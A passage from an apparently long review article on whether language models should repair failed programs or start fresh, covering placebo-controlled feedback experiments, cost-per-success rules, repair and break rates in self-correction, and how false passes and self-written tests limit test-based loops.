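The generic advice served as a placebo. It had the same layout and number of bullet points as the test results, but no information about the failure. Real test results did better. Of the tasks solved with only one of the two, 22 were solved with test results and 7 with the placebo, a split that would be unlikely by chance.

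Prompts that included the failed program also told the model that its solution had failed and that it should write a different one. İşcan tested the effect of this instruction by adding it to the blind prompt. The models still solved 23 tasks, so the instruction explains little of the drop from 26 to 8. Most of the drop comes from the failed program or the length it adds to the prompt.

Each condition had 26 successes, but only six tasks were solved under both, so each had 20 successes that the other lacked. When success is this rare, two runs of the same method could also solve largely different tasks by luck, so the small overlap doesn't show that the two approaches suit different tasks.

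### Why the two studies disagree about test output

In both experiments, small models did worse after seeing a failed program with no explanation than after a fresh request. Test output did not make repair clearly better than blind resampling in either experiment. Compared with a placebo, test output had no measurable benefit in Verma's experiment but more than doubled the number of tasks solved in İşcan's.

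The choice of tasks may explain part of the difference. Verma retried every task that a model had failed once, and many of those needed only another try. İşcan's models had already failed eight times, so a specific counterexample was more likely to help. İşcan's prompts also included up to six failed tests and the program that had passed the most visible tests so far. The scoring can't explain the difference, because Verma took the feedback from the same tests used for scoring, which should have favoured repair.

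Chance may explain the rest. Verma's 3B model solved about ten more tasks with test output than with the placebo, out of roughly 150 that needed a retry. That is proportionally about as large as İşcan's 15 out of 290, but too few to be statistically convincing. With the 1.5B model, the closest in size to İşcan's, the difference was zero. İşcan's result is also uncertain. In a separate sample of 60 failed tasks, the placebo did slightly better than real test results, and in later experiments on programs that had come close to passing, the most promising kinds of feedback only matched their placebos.

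### Equal money and equal tokens

Comparing methods by number of attempts can make repair look better than it is if a repair costs more than a fresh attempt. Repairs often do cost more with agents, which reread their growing history at each step, though Arimbur found that repair used 11% to 54% fewer tokens than resampling in a simple loop. Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, compared methods by price. They tested models including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on 216 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces, with a budget of $2 per problem. They spent this on independent single calls, one run of SWE-agent (software that lets a model write, run and debug code in a terminal), or three shorter runs of SWE-agent.

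Independent calls solved more problems than agents did for the same money, on both easy and hard problems. They also solved more for the same number of model calls, so the higher price of an agent's calls does not fully explain the difference. A second model reviewed the agents' failed runs and found that the most common weakness, in 19.3% of cases, was an algorithm too slow for the problem. In 7.4% of cases, it found that the agent kept making small changes to an approach that could not work.

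The Codeforces judge probably accounts for some of the gap. Independent calls succeeded if it accepted any of their programs, which could mean dozens of submissions, while an agent run seems to have depended on one final program. The comparison therefore favours independent calls more than it would if nobody could check each answer.

In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) removed the checker. Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters answered 150 questions from each of two mathematics benchmarks. The baseline asked the same question several times and took the most common answer, using as many output tokens as the method under test. Self-Refine scored 3.6 to 6.3 points below this baseline in all six combinations of model and benchmark. A version of Reflexion that always made three further attempts scored 4.2 to 10.1 points below it. Seven of these twelve differences were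 too large to attribute to chance. The original Reflexion lets the model decide whether to try again, and the smallest model never did because it judged all its answers correct.

None of these methods had any outside signal, so the experiment did not test repair with real test output. It does show that criticising and rewriting an answer can be a poor use of tokens even when no checker is available to pick out a correct answer.

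### The case for repair in stronger models

The anchoring penalty had almost disappeared at 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Adnan and Kuhn tested four Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on tasks that an ordinary loop had failed to solve with a first attempt and five repairs. They then allowed six more calls, either to write six fresh programs or to write one fresh program and repair it up to five times, with a trace of the variables' values written into the code as comments.

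On BigCodeBench, a set of practical Python tasks, repair with traces solved 299 of 1,014, while writing fresh programs solved 227. (The counts give 29.5% for repair, although the paper's abstract has 26.7%.) Repair's advantage grew with model size. The smallest model solved 93 with repair and 84 with fresh programs, and the largest solved 58 and 34. Adnan and Kuhn explain that a capable model tends to write the same wrong program when asked again, so it needs new information to write a different one. Traces also reduced the share of repair attempts that resubmitted identical code, from 28% in the ordinary loop to 8%.

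On LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, starting again solved 29 of 449 tasks and repair solved 22, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the tests were hidden, so the model often learned only that its program had failed. But traces gave no real advantage on the visible tests either. Adnan and Kuhn suspect that the models had usually chosen the wrong algorithm, in which case a trace accurately records the run of a program whose basic approach is wrong.

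This is good evidence that repair can beat resampling, but weaker evidence that the traces help. The experiment didn't test writing a fresh program and then repairing it with ordinary error messages, which might have worked nearly as well. All the BigCodeBench tests were also visible, so some repairs may have passed them without solving the task.

Yen and colleagues' results for Sonnet 4.6 support the same conclusion. The model did much better on coding problems when told only that an attempt had "failed" than when it made fresh attempts.

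### Repository work

Starting again takes more work when an agent is working on a repository, the full collection of files in a software project, because it has to find the relevant code before it can change anything. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) used 147,002 recorded agent runs to estimate the effect of restarting. They stopped some runs after 20,000 tokens, replaced each with another recorded attempt at the same task, and held the two to a shared token limit. In their largest collection, only about a third of the runs had edited any code by 20,000 tokens.

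Letting the original run continue solved more tasks at a lower average cost than restarting in 216 of the 224 settings tested. With a limit of 75,000 tokens, for example, continuing solved 46.2% of tasks in the largest collection, while restarting the half of runs that a prediction model scored as least promising solved 41.5%. The prediction model could distinguish hard tasks from easy ones to some extent, but it was no better than chance at distinguishing successful runs from failed runs on the same task.

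These results concern unfinished runs, many of which would have succeeded anyway. In *PAUSE* (2026), by contrast, agents resumed 223 failed repository runs from a point just before their first code edit, with no new guidance, and only 9 succeeded.

Failed work can also mislead models much stronger than those in the placebo tests. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave five recent models repositories containing an incorrect solution that another agent had submitted as complete. The models received the original request but no hint that the earlier attempt had failed. The table compares their success rates when starting from these repositories and from clean ones on the same tasks.

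| Model | Clean repository | Repository with failed work |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 72.2% | 20.0% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 68.9% | 15.4% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 65.6% | 33.5% |
| Kimi K2.8 Preview | 57.8% | 13.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 51.1% | 30.6% |

The median inherited solution already passed 98.4% of the hidden tests. Yet in 59% to 88% of the unsuccessful runs, depending on the model, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the start. The same models passed most of those tests when they started from a clean repository. Every model looked at the inherited changes, but none discarded them and started over.

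This looks like anchoring on a larger scale, but it doesn't test repair with feedback. A failed test or a message saying "this is wrong" might have prompted the models to look harder. There still seems to be no published comparison of repair and fresh attempts at equal cost for the leading models of late 2026.

### A rule for comparing costs

When two methods differ in both price and success rate, a short calculation shows which is the better use of a fixed budget. Suppose that one attempt costs c dollars and succeeds with probability p. A budget of C dollars buys C/c attempts. If the attempts are independent, the probability that all of them fail is

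(1 − p)^(C/c) = e^(−sC), where s = −ln(1 − p)/c.

The method with the higher score s therefore has the lower chance of failure. Dong and Shigida show that when the budget is large compared with the price of an attempt, mixing methods does no better than using the highest-scoring method alone. Each dollar spent on a method adds that method's score to the exponent, so a dollar spent on a lower-scoring method adds less.

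Take a single model call that costs $0.02 and succeeds 20% of the time, and an agent run that costs $0.20 and succeeds 60% of the time. Their scores are

−ln(0.8)/0.02 ≈ 11.2 and −ln(0.4)/0.20 ≈ 4.6.

The call is better value than the agent run, even though it fails 80% of the time. Ten calls cost as much as one agent run, and the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The agent run would need the same success rate to be equally good value.

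The same score can show how long to let an agent run before starting again. A longer run is more likely to succeed but costs more. On one easy Codeforces problem, Dong and Shigida found that the cost grew roughly with the square of the number of calls, because each call included the whole history. The best length is the one with the highest score, and it may be quite short. But in repository work, a very short run scores close to zero however little it costs, because the agent is still reading files and has almost no chance of success.

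The rule depends on two assumptions. One is that attempts are independent, with the same chance of success each time. This can be reasonable for a single task, but it is badly wrong for an average over many tasks. Suppose a model solves half of its tasks 80% of the time and never solves the other half, so its average success rate is 40%. After one failure, the task is probably one the model never solves, and a fresh attempt has only a 13% chance of success. After two failures, the chance is 3%. A repair that works 20% of the time would therefore be a better choice than a fresh attempt after a single failure, even though 20% is below the 40% average. Real tasks show this pattern strongly. In Srinivasan and colleagues' data, repeated attempts at the same task mostly ended the same way.

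The other assumption is that a correct attempt can be identified. Ten programs with an 89% chance of including a correct one are of limited use without a way to tell which one is correct. Codeforces has a judge and benchmarks have tests, but many everyday requests come with neither.

### Choosing between repair and restart

A system can also combine the two approaches, and the result depends on how it divides its attempts between them. Olausson and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 on APPS. Writing ten programs and repairing each once gave a pass rate 1.05 times that of 20 fresh programs, while writing two programs and repairing each ten times gave 0.97 times the pass rate of 22 fresh programs. Starting with more programs makes it more likely that at least one is close enough to correct for a repair to succeed.

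These proportions were fixed in advance. A more flexible system decides after each failure whether to repair an existing program or write a new one. Tang and colleagues, who developed one such system, REx, describe this choice as a trade-off between exploration and exploitation. Repairing the best program so far is exploitation because it builds on what the model has already found, which a restart would discard even if it were nearly right. But a system that only repairs can get stuck on a bad idea, and writing a new program lets it explore other approaches.

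The number of tests a program passes could guide the choice between repairing it and starting again. İşcan divided the 290 cases by the share of visible tests the best earlier program had passed. Repair with test results solved 8 fewer tasks than blind resampling where that program had passed none, and 10 more where it had passed at least a third. That suggests repairing near misses and starting again otherwise. However, İşcan made the division after seeing the results, and the later experiments on near misses didn't find that feedback beat a placebo. Adnan and Kuhn instead base their advice on the type of task. They recommend using a trace when a visible test exposes a wrong output, and starting again when the failing test is hidden or the problem needs a clever algorithm.

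*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) describes a way to reuse part of a failed attempt in repository work. A small model watches each run and stops it if it seems likely to fail. A new run then starts with the old run's code edits but without the reasoning that misled it. According to Srinivasan and colleagues, this raised the share of tasks solved by Qwen3.6-27B from 66.6% to 71.8% in one configuration, while restarting from scratch reached only 66.8%. In Li and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, inherited edits did great harm, possibly because the edits in Srinivasan and colleagues' study came from interrupted runs and so were less likely to look like a finished solution.

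## When do repeated revisions improve answers, and when do they stall or do harm?

A loop that revises only failed programs cannot break a correct one. Many loops have no test to identify failures, so the model revises its correct answers too. Whether such a loop helps depends on the repair rate, r, which is the chance that one round corrects a wrong answer, and the break rate, b, which is the chance that one round makes a right answer wrong.

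### Accuracy from one round to the next

Suppose that a share A of the answers is correct before a round. A share 1 − b of these stays correct, and a share r of the wrong ones becomes correct. Accuracy after the round is therefore

A(1 − b) + (1 − A)r.

The change in accuracy is (1 − A)r − Ab, the repaired answers minus the broken ones. It is positive when

r/b > A/(1 − A).

The right-hand side is the odds that an answer was already correct. With r = 0.30 and b = 0.05, r/b is 6. At 60% accuracy the odds are 1.5, so a round raises accuracy to 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.69. At 90% accuracy the odds are 9, so the same round lowers accuracy to 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.885.

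If the two rates stay the same, accuracy settles where repairs and breakages cancel out. Setting (1 − A)r equal to Ab gives a limit of r/(r + b), here 0.30/0.35, or about 0.857. Each round multiplies the distance from this limit by 1 − r − b, here 0.65. Writing L for the limit and A₀ for the starting accuracy, accuracy after t rounds is

L − (1 − r − b)ᵗ(L − A₀).

The last term shrinks towards zero, so the starting accuracy makes no difference in the long run.

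A sound test passes every correct program and rejects every wrong one. With such a test, the loop leaves passing programs alone, so b becomes 0 and the limit becomes 100%.

| Round | No test, from 60% | No test, from 90% | Sound test, from 60% | Sound test, from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.0% | 88.5% | 72.0% | 93.0% |
| 2 | 74.9% | 87.5% | 80.4% | 95.1% |
| 3 | 78.7% | 86.9% | 86.3% | 96.6% |
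| Limit | 85.7% | 85.7% | 100% | 100% |

The model is no better at repair in the right-hand columns, since r is 0.30 throughout. All the test does there is show which answers to leave alone. (Real tests are less than sound.)

### Do real models follow the formula?

*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) explains that the formula for a single round holds exactly for any set of answers checked before and after a revision. Using it to predict results in later rounds or on other tasks requires assuming that the rates will stay the same.

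Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, tested whether the two rates stay constant from round to round. Eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, answered questions from eight datasets covering arithmetic, code, reading and general knowledge. The researchers then gave each model the question and its latest answer again, for five rounds. They estimated the rates from a single round and used them to predict accuracy in the others. The predictions were close to the measured values, and accuracy approached the predicted limit without passing it.

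They also chose Llama 3 8B's starting answers so that 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of them were correct. Accuracy converged on the same value from all six starting points. When they used the answer key to stop revision at the first correct answer, accuracy rose well past that value, as the formula predicts for b = 0.

The set-up favoured the formula because each prompt contained only the latest answer, so earlier rounds could influence the model only through that answer. The models also had no error messages to work from, and Yang and colleagues leave loops with outside feedback to later research.

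### Why accurate models have more to lose

The odds A/(1 − A) rise steeply with accuracy, from 3 at 75% to 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. Reitich points out that at 95% accuracy, no repair rate can make up for a break rate above 1/19, or about 5.3%, because so few wrong answers are left to repair. This base-rate effect means that the same revision step can help a weak model and harm a strong one.

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) reports two results that show the effect well because their repair rates happen to be equal. One is from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and the other is from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages.

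| | Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K | Llama 3.1 70B on BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of first answers | 17.4% | 89.3% |
| Wrong answers repaired | 381 of 1,089 (35.0%) | 122 of 349 (35.0%) |
| Right answers broken | 44 of 230 (19.1%) | 159 of 2,921 (5.4%) |
| Change in accuracy | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

The smaller model was more than three times as likely to change a right answer to a wrong one, but its score still rose because it started with so few right answers. Its starting score was far below its usual score on GSM8K, so some of the successful revisions probably fixed unfinished or badly formatted answers rather than bad arithmetic.

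Stronger models may also correct a smaller share of their own errors. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, a 2026 comparison of three older models, GPT-3.5 corrected 68% of its errors over three rounds and a Claude model corrected 61%. A more accurate DeepSeek model corrected 20% and gained almost nothing after the first round. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's. The proposed explanation is that a strong model rarely makes slips, so most of its errors are in how it set up the problem, and revision seldom fixes those.

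The limit r/(r + b) is also the break-even accuracy, above which revision breaks more answers than it repairs. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) gives both rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three difficult question sets. With CoVe, in which the model writes questions to check its own answer, the model repaired 40.8% of wrong answers and broke 7.5% of right ones, so the break-even accuracy is about 84%. With RARR, which looks up evidence, the rates were 47.1% and 4.5%, so the break-even accuracy is about 91%.

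### Revising without outside help

Unaided self-correction lost credibility in 2023, when Huang, Chen and colleagues published *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. GPT-4 solved 191 of 200 GSM8K problems at first and 183 after one round of revising its own answers. The totals don't show how many answers changed, but Reitich calculates that GPT-4 corrected between 0 and 9 of the nine wrong answers and made between 8 and 17 of the right ones wrong. When Huang and colleagues let it revise only the wrong answers, it reached 195, which means it corrected four of the nine.

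The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) attributed the difficulty of self-correction to the feedback. It found no earlier work in which prompting a model for feedback on its own answers had improved them on general tasks. Self-correction did work when the model received reliable external feedback, when it had large-scale training for self-correction, or on a few unusually suitable tasks, such as those where the answer splits into separate parts.

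*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) splits each rate into two factors. The repair rate, r, is the chance of flagging a wrong answer times the chance of fixing a flagged one. The rate of breaking right answers, b, is the chance of wrongly flagging a right answer times the chance of then spoiling it. In the chemistry experiments, models that got the correct reference value along with the flag fixed 80% to 97% of flagged errors. The system flagged 19% to 94% of errors, depending on the type of task, and this difference accounted for most of the variation in benefit.

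Telling a model only that its answer is wrong may help little. In an experiment in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), five models answered four-option questions and were then told which of their answers were wrong. Compared with ordinary self-correction, this added between 1.1 points (DeepSeek-R1) and 7.4 points (GPT-4o). A model that ruled out its first choice and guessed among the other three would fix a third of its wrong answers on average, so a modest repair rate in such a test is weak evidence that the model understood its mistake.

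Models seem to miss some errors out of habit rather than inability. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compares how well models correct an error in their own output and the same error from someone else. For 14 open models without reasoning training, the average shortfall on their own errors was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" to the end of the output reduced this shortfall by 89.3%. The suggested cause is that human-written training examples rarely show people correcting their own mistakes.

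Revision can also do harm when a model flags a right answer as wrong. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), eight open models checked their own solutions to reasoning problems. If a model flagged a solution as wrong, it identified the first faulty step and restarted from there. The models flagged 68.3% of wrong solutions, but also about a third of the right ones. Overall, they made 10.9% of right answers wrong and corrected 6.2% of wrong ones.

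Samanta and colleagues then tried a stricter rule, under which a model revised a solution only if nine separate checks all rejected it. False alarms fell to about 5%, but the models caught only 34.7% of wrong solutions. They broke 6.0% of right answers and repaired 3.5% of wrong ones, so the ratio of repairs to new errors hardly improved. With an answer key in place of these checks, the same procedure raised accuracy by 20% to 40% over ordinary step-by-step answers.

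Newer models still have trouble judging their own work. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, a study of 86 competition mathematics problems, GPT-5.4-mini wrote eight solutions to each problem. At least one was correct for 54.7% of the problems, but the model picked a correct one for only 41.9%. Its choices gave 36% of the improvement that perfect selection would have given, compared with 43% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

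Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (2026), measured how often revision fixed wrong answers and how often it broke correct ones, for seven models on arithmetic, harder mathematics and general reasoning. Repeated revision raised o3-mini's accuracy by 3.4 points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 0.6 points, and left o4-mini's unchanged. The other four, including GPT-5, lost accuracy. The three models that did not lose accuracy each broke fewer than 0.5% of their correct answers.

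Liu and Meng also changed the prompt so that the model had to verify its answer before revising it. GPT-4o-mini's break rate fell from 2% to zero, and revision raised its score by 0.2 points instead of lowering it by 6.2. A 2% break rate can lower the score by at most 2 points in one round, so the original loss must have built up over several rounds. The gain was small because the model, under the new prompt, kept its right answers but didn't fix many wrong ones. Liu and Meng suspect that a higher repair rate requires training.

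Their boundary, a break rate of 0.5%, separates good results from bad ones only among models that are already very accurate or correct very few of their wrong answers. In Zhang's data, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 changed 4.2% of its right answers on GSM8K to wrong ones, but its accuracy still rose 6.5 points from 79.5% because it corrected almost half of its wrong answers.

In Zhang's full results, which cover 29 open models and three benchmarks, one revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and benchmark. Losses were most common on BoolQ (20 of 28), a benchmark of yes/no questions. Switching a wrong answer there always corrects it, but an uncertain model can just as easily switch a right answer to a wrong one. Zhang also gave 11 models five instructions for revising the same first answers on BoolQ. All five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request lowered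 it least, and instructions that pushed harder for a different answer lowered it more.

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) reports more favourable results. Unaided revision raised the average score across models on every benchmark. Gemini Pro gained less than weaker models on two difficult question sets, perhaps because it already corrects itself while reasoning towards its first answer. Revision made Claude Haiku 4.5 worse at Codenames, a game of giving one-word clues. The model replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, discarding good clues as well as bad ones.

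The 2023 result was therefore right about GPT-4 on easy arithmetic but does not hold for all language models. Unaided revision can help when first answers are often wrong and the model can recognise its mistakes, but it is a poor default for a model that is right nine times out of ten.

### Where the two-state model breaks down

Some wrong answers in code are much more likely to be repaired than others, although the formula gives them all the same chance. In *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote several programs for each task in four benchmarks, in Python and Java, and then revised the failures for up to ten rounds. A failed program was 36 times more likely to be repaired if another first attempt at the same task had passed than if all of them had failed.

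Repair therefore worked best where a fresh attempt also had a reasonable chance, as Olausson and colleagues had found in 2023.

Suppose that a language model starts at 90% accuracy with a sound test. Half of its failures each have a 60% chance of being repaired per round, and the other half are never repaired. The average repair rate is 30%, as before, and the first round still raises accuracy to 93%. After three rounds, the two-state model predicts 96.6%, but the true figure is 94.7%, and accuracy can never exceed 95%.

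In the study, the first revision similarly produced 53% of the total improvement in the share of tests passed. After that revision, programs that eventually recovered were already 46 percentage points ahead of those that never did. In about 38% of the runs that never recovered, the model produced the same wrong program ten times.

Putting the full history of attempts into the prompt raised that figure to about 49%. It did not improve the overall recovery rate, and it lowered the rate on the competition problems (APPS-Comp) by 7.5 points. Anchoring is a plausible cause, since a long history repeatedly shows the model its own failed approach.

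Repeated revision can also alternate between the same versions of an answer. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) prompted two small models to repeatedly find and fix bugs in 800 C++ programs that people had submitted to programming contests. Some of the programs were already correct, and the models had no tests or task descriptions. In one run, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite changed a length from `l - k + 1` to `l - k`, then changed it back in the next round, and would have kept alternating indefinitely.

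Such cycles were more common when the model could fix only one bug per round than when it rewrote the whole file. With one fix per round, in runs that began with a correct program, Gemini broke 29.3% of correct programs and repaired 6.2% of faulty ones at each step. In runs that began with a faulty program, it repaired 2.3%. When Gemini rewrote whole files, it broke 4.0% of correct programs and repaired 10.1% of faulty ones at each step. In both setups, the repair rate depended on more than the model. The break rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the models had to guess what each program was for.

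The rates also change with the mix of tasks. Reitich measured them on arithmetic problems at five difficulty levels and used them to predict accuracy on new problems. When the new problems had the same mix of levels, the predictions were off by an average of 0.8 points. When the new problems all came from a single level, the average error rose to 7.1 points, and using separate rates for each level reduced it to 3.8.

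### When to stop

If the tests are reliable, the loop should stop as soon as a program passes. Reitich asked Llama 3.2 to revise 357 programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28 of them. When the prompt also included material from a second model, it broke 100.

Without a test, a developer can measure r and b on a sample of tasks with known answers and compare r/b with the odds A/(1 − A). In the two-state model, as long as r + b is less than 1, later rounds change accuracy in the same direction as the first, but by less each time. If the first round lowers accuracy, the loop should not run at all. If it raises accuracy, the stopping point depends on what a round costs. In the example that starts at 60%, the first three rounds add 9.0, 5.9 and 3.8 points. The sample has to resemble the real tasks, and the measurements have to use the same prompt as the final system, because both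 the tasks and the prompt affect r and b.

In the mixed example above, a system with a limited budget should instead give up early on a program that keeps failing and use the rest of the budget on a fresh attempt or another task. The first repair has a 30% chance of success, but the chance drops after each failure, as it does with fresh attempts. It falls to 17% for the second repair, 8% for the third and 4% for the fourth.

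A fixed cap of two rounds would be too strict for some models, though. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini improved steadily over successive attempts, while models without reasoning training levelled off early. Lack of progress is a better reason to stop than the number of rounds, and the clearest sign of it is a program that exactly repeats an earlier one. If the model's output involves no randomness and the prompt contains only the latest program, the loop will then cycle forever. Comparing each new program with all the earlier ones takes almost no compute and catches cycles of any length.

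The system also has to choose which answer to return. In the unaided loop that Samanta and colleagues tested, the break rate depended heavily on how the loop ended. It was 2.5% when the model eventually accepted a solution (with a repair rate of 6.4%), 51.3% when the model judged a solution wrong but could not find a faulty step, and 77.4% when it ran out of rounds. They therefore returned the model's first answer in the last two cases, which turned a net loss into a net gain after nearly every round.

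A more ambitious approach is to predict which answers will benefit before revising any. Zhang trained small classifiers to do this from features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence. On BoolQ, revising every answer lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only those the classifier selected raised it to 86.0%. But on a causal reasoning test, revising every answer raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while using the classifier left it at 56.1%. Zhang describes these results as exploratory, partly because the surviving records don't show that every classifier was tested on entirely new examples.

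## How good must the tests be?

Real tests can produce false passes, where a wrong program passes, and false failures, where a correct program fails. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated sampling, points out that unit tests can produce both because they treat a program as a black box and don't cover every case. The repaired median function was a false pass, since it still crashed on an empty list. The benchmark test that OpenAI found in its audit produces false failures because it imports a function by a name that was never announced.

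In a loop that stops at the first pass, a false pass makes a wrong program the final answer. A false failure keeps the loop going after a correct program has been found. If the system then makes a fresh attempt, it only wastes some computing, but if it asks for a revision, the model may break the correct program, a risk that a sound test removes.

### Why more attempts don't solve the problem

Suppose 30% of independent attempts are right, and the tests accept all of these and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, 30 right programs and 7 wrong ones pass, so an accepted program is right 30/37, or 81%, of the time. Extra attempts make it more likely that some program passes, but they don't change this proportion. If only 5% of attempts are right, 5 right programs pass for every 9.5 wrong ones, and an accepted program is right 34% of the time.

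Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula that also covers false failures. Let p be the chance that an attempt is right, q the share of right programs that pass, and f the share of wrong programs that pass. A single attempt produces a right program that passes with probability a = qp, and a passing program of either kind with probability s = qp + f(1 − p). The loop returns a right answer at attempt i if the first i − 1 programs fail the tests and the next one is right and passes, which has probability (1 − s)^(i−1) × a. Adding these probabilities over N attempts gives

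(a/s) × [1 − (1 − s)^N].

The bracketed term is the chance that at least one program passes, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The fraction a/s is the chance that an accepted program is right, and the formula's value cannot exceed it. The table applies the formula to the two examples.

| Attempts allowed | Right answer returned, if 30% of attempts are right | Right answer returned, if 5% are right |
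|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 48.9% | 9.3% |
| 5 | 73.0% | 18.7% |
| 10 | 80.3% | 27.3% |
| No limit | 81.1% | 34.5% |

False failures alone slow the loop but leave the ceiling at 100%, because a/s equals 1 whenever f is 0. When the tests also pass some wrong programs, false failures lower the ceiling too. If the tests in the first example also rejected half of the right programs, 15 right and 7 wrong programs out of every 100 would pass, and the ceiling would drop from 81% to 68%.

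A system with only one attempt cannot recover from a false failure. Iyengar gives an example from SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real bug reports that OpenAI audited. A coding agent solved 32.5% of the tasks when it submitted its only patch unchecked. It solved 25.1% when a language model screened the patch first and rejected it if the patch seemed more likely wrong than right.

The share of wrong programs that pass depends on the model as well as the tests. Iyengar checked HumanEval's original tests against the much larger HumanEval+ set. The original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the rate rose almost in step with ability, presumably because stronger models make subtler mistakes.

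Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, used the same two test sets and found that weaker models were more prone to false passes. This is compatible with Iyengar's seemingly opposite result because Stroebl et al. measured the share of passing programs that are wrong, while Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that pass. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, then 88% of its passing programs are right. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, the figure is 97%, because the strong model writes far fewer wrong programs.

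A weak model with unlimited attempts can therefore still do worse than a strong model with one attempt, as Stroebl and colleagues found when they compared many weaker models with GPT-4o. In one of their false passes, the task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. The program turned decimals into whole numbers, but the original tests contained only whole numbers, so they missed the error.

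When tasks vary in difficulty, a program that first passes at a late attempt is less likely to be correct than one that passes early. Suppose half the tasks are like the first example and half like the second. A program that passes at the first attempt is right 68% of the time, but one that first passes at the tenth is right only 41% of the time, because by then the loop has finished most of the easier tasks.

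Stroebl and colleagues saw the same decline in real data and asked when it would be better to stop trying. They counted a right answer as a gain of 1 and a false pass as a loss. With a loss of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, even if computing was free. In the first example above, an accepted answer would then be worth 0.81 − 4 × 0.19, or about 0.05, on average, so the loop would barely be worth running. In the second example, it would do more harm than good. The right size for the loss depends on the application, and they offer no evidence of its size in practice.

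### When the model writes its own tests

Agents that have no tests often write their own. Suppose a model writes the faulty median function from the earlier example, which returns the upper of the two middle values when the number of values is even. It then writes the test `median([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 3`. The function passes because the test contains the same error. Some of Reflexion's false passes on MBPP may have happened this way.

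An error in the test alone can instead make a correct program fail. If the program correctly returns 2.5 but the test expects 3, the model may change the program to return 3.

Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, measured how much harm this does. Four models each wrote ten tests per problem from its description, ran their programs on these tests and could revise the programs up to twice. The feedback on a failed test included its input, the expected output and the actual output. A second version of the experiment used the benchmark's tests instead of the model's own. The table shows pass rates on HumanEval+ and the share of HumanEval problems for which every expected output in the model's own tests was right.

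| Model | First attempt | After two rounds with the benchmark's tests | After two rounds with its own tests | Own test sets without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 92.1% | 85.4% | 59.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0% | 94.5% | 79.3% | 56.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8% | 81.7% | 67.1% | 49.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.7% | 84.1% | 75.6% | 44.5% |

Every model improved when it used the benchmark's tests as feedback and got worse when it used tests it had written itself. About 85% to 90% of the individual expected outputs in the models' own tests were correct, but one error in a set of ten is enough to reject a correct program. If GPT-4o's errors had been randomly distributed, only about a third of its test sets would have had no errors. In fact, 59% had none, so the errors were concentrated in certain problems, as they would be if the model had misunderstood those problems.

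On HumanEval and MBPP, a program that failed the model's own tests was more often right than wrong. Most first attempts were right, so even a modest rate of false failures produced more false failures than genuine ones. The same base-rate effect makes unaided revision risky for accurate models. On LiveCodeBench, where the problems are harder, most failures were genuine. GPT-4o's pass rate rose from 46.0% to 49.1% when the feedback was only that its program had failed, and to 48.0% when the feedback also included the failed test. None of the other three models improved, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass rate fell from 55.8% to 49.3% when the feedback included the failed tests.

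More detail made the results worse because it included wrong expected outputs. Chen, Tao and colleagues therefore left out both the expected output and the verdict. The model received only the test's input and the values of the program's variables at each stage, and had to judge whether the program was right. All four models gained 0.5 to 1.6 points on LiveCodeBench after two rounds, but results on the easier problems were mixed.

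Adding checks doesn't necessarily help if they tend to make the same mistakes. In data that Iyengar analysed, eight language models judged answers to mathematics problems, and a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight. Taking the majority of nine judgments instead of a single judgment changed the share of problems solved by at most 0.3 percentage points. On a set of science questions, where fewer of the judges accepted wrong answers, it raised the share by as much as 4.8 points.

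### Can feedback improve the tests?

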